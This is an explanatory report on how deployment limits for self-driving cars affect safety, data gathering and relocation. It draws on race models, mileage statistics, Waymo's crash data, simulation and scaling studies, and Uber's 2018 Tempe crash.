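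Choi and colleagues say their framework also applies to autonomous vehicles. They recommend making firms liable for more of the harm, reducing the advantage of going first and, where that isn't enough, regulating deployment directly. They argue for making firms wait when the possible harm is very large, but this assumes that the later period doesn't count for much more than the first. If it does, early deployment can be better for the public, because an unsafe product does its damage early and then comes off the market. Their model also omits spending on safety, so a firm can't use the waiting time to build a safer product.

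### Rules that bind the wrong party or the wrong risk

A rule can backfire even if nobody leaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that build a product together and share the revenue. A general developer makes an AI model and invests in its performance and safety, then a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine and may invest further. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both. Laufer and colleagues say a rule backfires if total safety investment ends up lower than it would be without the rule.

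Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rule the general developer would raise safety to 4 and the specialist would then raise it to 6. A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach 5. The developer knows the specialist must reach 5 from any starting point, so the developer stops at 1 to save money. The specialist then raises safety only to 5, and the product reaches the market less safe than it would have been without the rule.

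Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect whenever costs are quadratic, so that each further step costs more than the last, and the companies would invest something in both performance and safety without a rule. In their model, a minimum imposed only on the general developer never backfires. Suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its share. The result depends on the general developer moving first and the specialist being able to make up any missing safety, which it can't do if the flaw lies deep in a model it did not build. The model also has no rival developers, so it explains shirking within a supply chain better than a data race.

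A strict rule can also do harm if it punishes risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that race for a large prize and can follow or skip safety precautions. Skipping them makes a team *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out everything it has won. If both teams skip precautions, they gain as a group when *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so at one and a half times the speed they gain at any risk below 33 percent. But teams that copy whoever is doing best will drift toward skipping precautions at any risk up to about 78 percent. A rule therefore helps when the risk is between 33 and about 78 percent, but below 33 percent, punishing every team that skips precautions makes the group worse off.

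Whether a limit is over-regulation depends on whose losses are counted. In this model, a team that causes a disaster loses its own winnings, but bystanders are not harmed. If hasty testing also hurts the public, as in the two-firm example, the range of risks worth taking shrinks and could disappear. The 33 percent figure is therefore no guide for cars on public roads.

Han and colleagues propose a more useful alternative, in which teams may promise one another to follow the precautions, and only those that break the promise are slowed down as a penalty. This allows risk-taking where the risk is low, and where a rule is needed it produces more safe behavior than punishment alone. The voluntary federal testing program that Farrah supports is somewhat similar, but it would need a penalty for companies that broke its terms.

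Disclosure can also make a race more dangerous. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a firm's public warning about a hazard lowers the chance of an accident by prompting defensive action, but it can also raise that chance by leading a rival to speed up its research. Stronger incentives to report improve safety only up to a certain level, and once the incentive is more than twice that level, public warnings add more risk than they remove.

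### Races between states

Governments have no regulator above them to impose a common rule. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the research group GovAI, models two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Their technical knowledge grows unpredictably, so the trailing state may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. A stronger version is more likely to win the advantage but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

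Stafford and colleagues find that a lagging state's behavior depends on how hostile the two states are and how far behind it is. If hostility is moderate or the gap is wide, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the gap is small, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. The researchers also find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total danger, because a state may then deploy a version it would otherwise have kept back. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the danger.

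A deployment limit that slows one country's developers could make that country the laggard, which in this model is most dangerous when it is close behind a rival it fears. But the winner in the model gains a decisive advantage over an enemy, so the argument fits military AI better than it fits Farrah's warning that China will take the lead in automated cars. RAND has also modeled an international race to AGI, in which states weigh the benefit of being first against shared dangers. Its results suggest that states will continue to have incentives to accelerate.

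### When people learn of a harm only by using the technology

How fast a technology should spread if nobody were racing is a separate question. Economists have studied it by imagining a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and does not know whether the technology will turn out to be harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a disaster that would leave some sectors unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the planner should start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and expand slowly at first, then faster once a disaster looks unlikely. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly,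 because its harms grow along with its abilities and the benefits lost to a short delay are small by comparison. Where regulators can't tailor taxes to each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

This is a good argument for deployment limits, but it assumes that society learns at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Under this assumption, a deployment limit creates no data gap, because society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology.

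Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls that assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by use. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible uses that have adopted the technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with a one-in-three chance, also does damage of 3 per period. Using it then breaks even on average, so any gain must come from learning. Gans's model gives these expected totals over the two periods, counted equally:

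| Share of uses adopted at first | If society can withdraw it | If society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.67 | 0 |

If society starts with half the uses, there is a five-in-six chance that no harm comes to light. The chance that the technology is harmful then drops to one in five, and everyone can adopt it. If harm does come to light, society withdraws the technology if it can. If it can't, it must live with the harm in half the uses, but starting with half is still the best choice in the right-hand column. Starting with all the uses would be certain to reveal any harm, but society would then be stuck with that harm in every use.

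A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road quickly, as Waymo did with its freeway service, so its deployment is closer to the middle column. Past crashes are permanent, but in the model they are part of the first period's damage. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so that release belongs in the right-hand column.

Gans finds that when society can withdraw a technology, it should adopt it everywhere or not at all, which seems to count against staged permitting. But the result depends on his assumption that a trial at a tenth of full scale has only a tenth of the chance of revealing a harm. If the technology has a 45 percent chance of being harmful, full adoption is worth 0.2 over the two periods, and a tenth-scale trial loses a little. If the small trial would instead catch a harm nine times in ten, it is worth about 0.43. The case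 for expanding in steps depends on how much a small deployment reveals, so it is weakest for dangers that appear only at scale, as in the San Francisco blackout.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that harms appear while people can still contain them. He does not recommend adopting AI everywhere at once.

Regulators also usually know less about the product than the developer does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that a tax equal to the expected harm doesn't solve this problem, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what the developer believes. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and an experiment in a regulatory sandbox, then use the results of the experiment to choose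 between public release and withdrawal. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also arrives at something like a sandbox, for a regulator who doesn't know how the evidence will arrive and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Such a scheme keeps the developer responsive to bad news. If the developer becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

### What the models leave out

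None of the published models lets a developer gather data under one set of rules and use them under another, although this is why leaving could benefit a company that wants to return with a better product. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) comes closest because it connects rules to data. It shows that a newcomer with limited data can enter a market against an incumbent with unlimited data if the newcomer faces a strictly weaker safety requirement. A looser rule can therefore make up for a lack of data, with some loss of safety, but both companies in the model compete in one market.

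The race models also leave out relocation. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models act out a game between users, developers and regulators, lists as a limitation that real companies may move to avoid burdensome rules. Without relocation, a model can show that a rule binding everyone calms a race, but not how often a real rule binds everyone. The race models also largely leave out companies redesigning products to fall outside a rule, which can be cheaper than moving.

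The two-firm example allows relocation but assumes that data from the looser place are as good as data from home. If those data have only some chance of being useful at home, hasty testing abroad is worthwhile only when the moving cost is below five times that chance, minus 3. When the data are certain to be useful, the moving cost must be below 2, as before. At an 80 percent chance it must be below 1, and at 60 percent or less neither firm would leave even if moving were free.

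If a state refuses to count miles driven elsewhere toward its permits, those miles are worth less to a company that wants to operate there. But the state can't stop the company from using the data from them to improve its software.

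## How much can be learned without full deployment?

Developers have little reason to evade a deployment limit if they can learn what they need while obeying it. They use field data both to find and fix faults in the software and to prove that the system is safe enough to release. A single near miss at an odd junction may be enough to correct a fault, but it gives almost no information about how often the car crashes. To prove that the system is safe enough, developers have to count rare events over a great many miles.

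### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of crashing in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A car with a high crash rate can still have a clean record by luck. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the crash rate at the value that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time, where e^(−*pn*) = 0.05. That gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. Zero crashes in *n* miles therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the crash rate is below about 3/*n* per mile.

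Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. Americans had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far, assuming nobody dies along the way. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require the fleet to be involved in (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, because the 95 percent margin of error on a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x* of the count. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

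Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove through test driving alone, before release, that their cars are safe as measured by deaths. Injuries are easier to test because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate below theirs. The same comparison for deaths takes 275 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo could drive in about 16 months at its current rate of more than 4 million miles a week. But it can drive that much only because several cities already let it carry passengers, so the evidence would come from the deployment it is supposed to justify.

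The 3/*n* rule shows how little the mileage in California's permit rules proves. A company that drives the required 50,000 miles without a crash has ruled out only crash rates above one in about 16,700 miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles on ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operates. The required 50,000 miles therefore can't rule out a car that crashes almost 15 times as often as people do, and a car that crashes five times as often would still finish without a crash 36 percent of the time. Even 500,000 crash-free miles, the distance California requires for heavy trucks, rule out only rates above one in about 167,000 miles, about one and a half times the human rate.

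These thresholds can catch a very bad system and make a company operate for a while before it advances, but they can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Miles with a safety driver are even weaker evidence, because they measure the car and the driver together.

The rule also assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the software does not change. A company that drives mostly on quiet roads, or replaces its software halfway through, has proved less than the formula implies. The risks are also not fully independent, since one citywide blackout can stall hundreds of cars at once.

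But 3/*n* leaves out everything a developer knew before road testing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem with colleagues objected that nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. The group asked how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already has. Suppose, with invented odds, that engineers are 90 percent sure their car crashes as often as a person and think there is a 10 percent chance that it crashes ten times as often. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the 10 percent falls to about 2 percent. If they had started at even odds, the same miles would leave a 14 percent chance that the car crashes ten times as often. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. But evidence from tracks and simulators matters because it affects how confident a developer is when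 road testing begins.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 170.7 million at the end of 2025. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |
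| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |

Waymo's cars have been in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

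Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It included only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total vehicle miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

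The most important choice is a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate are 32 percent of all injury crashes. The correction raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 percent instead of 82. The benchmark for serious injuries doesn't include this correction, so the 95 percent figure doesn't depend on it.

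Teoh and his IIHS colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by reducing Waymo's count rather than raising the human one. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, so the researchers read each incident report from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below human drivers' (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

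The results differed by city. The rate for all crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 3 percent higher. Teoh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo has yet to enter. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on operators' own reports of the crashes.

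Empty cars complicate the injury figures, because in 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crashes from every operator that reports to NHTSA. The study compared the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. Among crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those with driverless cars and 66 percent of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had someone in it, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the difference in severity, and the remaining difference still favors driverless cars. Waymo points out that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

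Comparisons by trip are also affected by the empty miles a robotaxi drives to reach its next passenger. According to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), David Zipper complained in early 2026 that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. If empty miles doubled the length of each trip, a crash rate 68 percent lower per mile would still make a robotaxi trip about 36 percent less likely to involve a crash than a trip in a private car. The later IIHS study resolves much of that uncertainty, at least for Waymo.

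Insurance claims provide a separate check because they depend on neither police records nor crash narratives. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS work. Still, Waymo's advantage on ordinary injury crashes is now well established, because three methods with different weaknesses give similar answers.

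### What the miles still can't show

Waymo's published data still don't show whether its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable streets were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven. One or none for Waymo's cars would be real evidence of an improvement. But the company publishes no separate figure for deaths, explaining that it has too few miles for a significant result.

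Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways because the company has driven few miles on them, and it stopped adding driverless miles there when it withdrew from freeways in November 2026. None of the cities in its record gets appreciable snow.

Small counts can also mislead. Over 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but they had only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. Five times the mileage was enough to settle the question: Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

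Developers start with little local evidence in a new city. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to show statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes. But typical drivers would have been in only 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo's zero could easily be luck. A new company can rely even less on Waymo's record. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles, according to Grzelewski.

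### How the substitutes work and where they fail

Testing with a safety driver is the closest substitute for real service, because the software drives in real traffic. When the driver takes over, engineers can replay the recorded scene and work out what the software would have done. But the driver prevents the crashes that would show how risky the software is, and how often drivers take over depends partly on how cautious they are. California made companies report these takeovers every year, but it cautioned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The state proposed replacing them with reports of events that depend less on judgment, such as hard braking above a set force and vehicles getting stuck.

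Some problems appear only when the driver's seat is empty. A police officer may wave at a car with no driver to respond, or a passenger may leave a door open and walk away. Supervised driving cannot show how well the company's remote staff cope with hundreds of calls for help at once.

*Closed tracks.* On a private course, engineers can stage a hazard with dummies and hired drivers and repeat it as often as they like. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 successful runs in a row show that the car fails that test less than 1 percent of the time. Tracks are good for testing dangers that are rare on the road but easy to describe, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. But engineers can stage only the dangers someone has thought of. Kalra and Paddock contrast driving software with curtain airbags, which engineers can test in a laboratory because they know the range of temperatures and impacts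 in advance. Nobody knows the full range of conditions in city traffic. After the federal committee warned about dark signals, a developer could have staged a dark signal at a track, but not a blackout across San Francisco.

In a simulator, the software drives through a computer model of a street, among road users that replay recorded movements or react according to a learned model of how people behave. It can crash any number of times without hurting anyone. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into them. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which road mileage can't yet supply. But every scene came from a crash that people had caused, so the test could not reveal mistakes that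 only a machine would make.

Simulators can also estimate crash rates. In *TeraSim* (2025), researchers ran the planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 simulated episodes. It crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave it perfect information about its surroundings, so this rate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors. Small flaws in the simulator hardly matter when the gap is that large, but they could matter a great deal for a car about as safe as a human driver. A slight error in how simulated pedestrians behave might be bigger than the difference in safety between the car and a person. Simulation can help developers learn more from their field data, but it can't fully replace that data because they need it to check the simulator.

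In silent running, a developer can install its software in cars that people drive and have it plan every move without touching the controls. Engineers then look for moments when its plan differed from what the driver did. The public faces only the ordinary risk of human driving, and a carmaker can do this in every car it sells. But the software's decisions are never carried out, so if it would have pulled out in front of a truck, nobody learns whether the truck would have braked.

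Researchers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the software steers, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that success in open-loop tests did not carry over to closed-loop tests. They trained a simple camera-based model at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its predictions of what the human driver would do kept improving throughout that range. When the model drove in a simulator, it stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and left the road about once per kilometer. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that carry the car into positions absent from the human driving data. They tested only two highway scenes with little traffic, so the result is more a reason for caution about silent running than a measure of how useful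 it is.

### Does more data keep making the driving better?

Waymo's own researchers reached a more hopeful result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025). They trained 84 models of different sizes on a dataset of 5.6 million miles, then had some of them drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or traveled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for training.

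Several differences could explain why Waymo's models improved in closed-loop driving while NVIDIA's stalled. The Waymo models received a structured description of the road and everything moving on it, while the NVIDIA model had to interpret camera images, and simulated images may not look exactly like real ones. Baniodeh and colleagues, the Waymo team, also increased model size and data together. Neither team measured crashes on real roads.

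All 5.6 million miles of data in the Waymo study were recorded while safety drivers drove the cars manually. California's permit holders together log over 9 million test miles a year, at the last count. A deployment limit that still allowed test cars would not have prevented anyone from collecting such data.

Baniodeh and colleagues also trained models on the surrounding traffic alone, leaving out the path of the test car. The models still learned to predict how the test car should move, and 10 miles of observing traffic helped as much as 2 to 3 miles of demonstration by the test car. A company could therefore learn a good deal from cars that only record the traffic around them. The benefit per mile may be smaller in practice, because all the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles and sensors.

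Naumann and colleagues estimated how quickly the returns from more driving data shrink. Starting from 8,192 hours, they projected that a 1 percent improvement in the model's prediction error would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement 29,000, and a 5 percent improvement 273,000. Their projections had tended to be optimistic, so more hours may be needed. A larger model matched the original's accuracy with about 3,000 hours, 63 percent less driving.

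The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding examples of rare scenarios helped a driving model more than adding randomly selected driving, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). Most recorded driving is lane-keeping, which made up 92 percent of NVIDIA's data. A developer can send a few cars to construction zones and busy junctions and learn more per mile than it would from a large fleet that goes wherever its passengers want. But it can target only the situations it knows to look for, and unplanned mileage is still the way to find the others.

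### The gap under a staged limit and under a ban

Suppose a city allows a company 200 driverless cars, the cap in the failed D.C. bill, and each car drives 150 miles a day. The fleet covers about 11 million miles a year. If the cars are about as safe as Waymo's, the crash rates above imply the following:

| What the developer needs to learn | Ban on field deployment | Safety drivers only | 200 driverless cars |
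|---|---|---|---|
| How local people drive | Yes, from human-driven cars | Yes | Yes |
| How the software handles real traffic | Only by simulation, tracks and silent running | Yes | Yes |
| How people treat a car with an empty driver's seat | No | No | Yes |
| Whether injuries are fewer than with human drivers | No | No | After about 6 months |
| Whether serious injuries are fewer | No | No | After about 16 months with none |
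| Whether deaths are fewer | No | No | After about 12 years with none |
| What happens when thousands of cars fail together | No | No | No |

Companies lose the most evidence when a state never lets them remove the safety driver, because they can improve their software but can't prove it works without a driver. A cap on driverless cars has a much smaller effect. It delays evidence on serious injuries by about a year compared with a very large fleet. It also leaves the death rate unmeasured for a long time, but the same was true during most of Waymo's uncapped growth.

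A ban is worse on almost every row, though a company banned in one city can still use what it learns in others. Waymo could enter Washington with everything its software learned in Phoenix, and would lack only local knowledge and proof that its cars work there. If every city had a ban, no company would have a driverless record from anywhere.

The evidence on training data weakens Kalra and Groves's assumption that cars could not improve quickly without widespread deployment. Much of the data that Waymo's researchers found useful could be collected without driverless cars, so a limit that allows a few hundred of them is unlikely to produce RAND's twenty-year wait. However, nobody has published an estimate of how much of Waymo's improvement came from its driverless miles, and carrying the public may have mattered more than the training studies can show.

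### Whether being first gives a lasting lead

A race to gather data makes sense only if the leader keeps its advantage, and the evidence suggests that a lead in improving a system fades. NVIDIA projects that, with the same model, a company with 34 times as much driving data as its rival would make predictions only 5 percent more accurate, and the rival could close that gap by building a better model. Early miles also matter less as fleets grow. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in all of 2020 and now covers that distance in about three hours.

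The leader keeps more of its advantage in rare situations. Waymo has probably encountered a once-in-a-million-miles situation about 270 times, compared with about five times for a company with 5 million miles. A difference of a few percent in average accuracy may hide a larger difference in these situations, which are where serious crashes come from. Rivals can use tracks and simulators to narrow this gap once they know a situation exists, and published crash reports help them learn of it.

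Waymo's record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe, so each rival has to drive its own miles, and a regulator that judges companies by their records gives the first one an advantage. But a rival with a fleet as large as Waymo's could drive as many miles in about ten months as Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. It would need money, cars and permission to run them without a driver. If permission is the hardest of these to get, the strongest reason to look for a more permissive state is to build a driverless record, because a company can gather much of its training data under supervision at home.

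## Do developers move to places with looser rules?

The best-known developer to leave a strict state is the ride-hailing company Uber, which was then building its own driving software. After a dispute with California in December 2016, it trucked a fleet of test cars from San Francisco to Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian fifteen months later. This doesn't prove that a deployment limit pushed Uber into more dangerous testing, because Uber was already testing in Arizona before the dispute and was back on California's roads within about three months.

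### Uber's quarrel with California

Uber started its San Francisco pilot without the testing permit that California required. It knew about the rule but argued that its cars were not autonomous vehicles, because a person had to watch them and step in when needed, according to KTVU's *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017). CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reported that Uber compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, which needs no such permit. But an employee at the wheel doesn't change a car's automation level, and other companies with similar technology had already obtained permits. During the dispute, a few of Uber's cars ran red lights, and state prosecutors threatened to take the company to court.

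On December 21 California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. It also offered to help Uber get a permit quickly (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). Uber put the cars on trucks the next morning and said it would expand its Arizona pilot within weeks (Kokalitcheva, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, 2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, contrasted his state's "wide open roads" with California's bureaucracy (quoted in Etehad, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, 2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation told other companies that the state required no special permits or licenses (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016).

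Eleven weeks after losing its registrations, Uber got the California permit it had refused to get earlier. The permit covered two cars and 48 backup drivers. Over the next year, the company tested about 20 cars in California, according to Automotive Fleet, while continuing its work in Arizona.

### What went wrong in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labeled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist at different times, and never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost track of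 where she had been, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It did not recognize that a collision was coming until 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature meant to prevent needless hard braking then delayed braking for another second.

Uber relied on the safety driver to catch such failures. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped too, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system working. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

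The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for the company's part in the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its managers rarely looked at video from the cameras pointed at the drivers. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's oversight committee met only twice and that nobody in the state government collected safety information from the companies.

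Uber was also in a hurry. In the fall of 2017 it cut its test staff from two people per car to one, over some employees' objections (Fortune, 2018). It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test vehicles. Days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller warned executives that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that backup drivers lacked proper training (Fortune, 2018).

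This is the clearest case on record of a developer cutting a safeguard to gather data faster, and it happened in a state with almost no deployment limit. That fits Koopman's argument that competition leads companies to cut corners better than the claim that strict rules do. The extra miles may also have been of little use. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop where the crash happened about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, and the software still could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

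### Did the permit rule cause the move?

The dispute clearly moved the 16 cars, which left the day after the DMV acted, but Uber was already in Arizona. The company had been working with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015, and it began testing on the state's public roads in August 2016, four months before the dispute, according to ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*. It kept testing in Arizona after it got its California permit, and by the time of the crash its Tempe center had grown to 40 cars and 254 operators. Uber would probably have had a large Arizona program without the dispute, though losing San Francisco may have made it grow sooner.

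A permit was not hard to get either. Etehad reported that twenty companies, including Google and Tesla, were following California's rules when Uber refused to. Uber avoided little by leaving except the paperwork and the reports, and the reports may have mattered more. California's permit holders had to disclose their crashes and how often drivers took over, while Ducey's 2015 order allowed testing with no reporting.

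Uber's figures would have compared poorly with Waymo's. In the months before the crash, Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's cars went about 5,600 miles in California, according to 12News. Companies count interventions differently and test on different roads, so the real gap in quality was probably smaller than the gap between these figures. Still, Uber had a reason to prefer a state that didn't require it to report its interventions. It never gave that as its reason for leaving, so this is a guess about its motive.

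### Would the same practices have failed in California?

Uber tested in both California and Arizona during the year before the crash, so the case comes close to the comparison the question needs, which is one company under two sets of rules. The NTSB describes the main conditions of a California permit for testing with a safety driver, and we can compare these with the failures it found in Tempe.

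| What went wrong in Tempe | What California's conditions would have done |
|---|---|
| The safety driver watched her phone | Required her to monitor the car, but Uber had already banned phones and rarely checked |
| Uber cut the staff in each car from two to one | Nothing |
| The software held off the brakes, and Volvo's braking was off | Required testing in controlled conditions first, which might have exposed the problem |
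| No state official saw how often the cars failed | Required crash reports and a yearly report of takeovers |

Most of the practices that led to Herzberg's death would therefore have been legal in San Francisco. In the ten months or so before the crash, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban and fired nine of them, but it still took the second person out of the car.

Reporting is the condition most likely to have made a difference, but the crash reports alone might not have alarmed anyone. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode across all the company's test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Miller's figure of one damaged car nearly every other day suggests a much higher rate, which is hard to explain unless much of the damage happened while people were driving or was left out of the NTSB's count. Nobody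 has published incidents and miles by state, so it's unclear whether Uber's cars did better under a permit.

A crash in San Francisco might have been less deadly because most streets there have a 25 mph limit, but the cars would also have met far more pedestrians. A permit doesn't guarantee safety either, since Cruise held one at the time of its 2023 crash.

If California had had no permit rule, Uber would have left its 16 cars in San Francisco, running the same software that had gone through red lights in its first few days there. So the rule moved that danger to Arizona, where the faster roads in Tempe may have made it somewhat worse.

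### Driverless trucks in Texas

Truck developers had a better reason to leave than Uber did. Until April 2026, California's weight limit meant they could not apply for a permit. Texas had passed a law in 2017 allowing driverless trucks. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas*, relying on a 2023 Bloomberg article, names Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik as companies with roots in California that took their testing to Texas.

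The early safety record of autonomous trucks in Texas looks good but is weak evidence that they are safe. Federal data showed fewer than 20 incidents there, all caused by other drivers. Jalopnik contrasts this with nearly half a million collisions involving large trucks nationwide in 2021, but acknowledges that there are far fewer autonomous trucks. Without the autonomous trucks' mileage, the crash rates can't be compared. Nor is it very reassuring that other drivers were to blame, since other vehicles also caused most of the incidents on Uber's record before its crash in Tempe.

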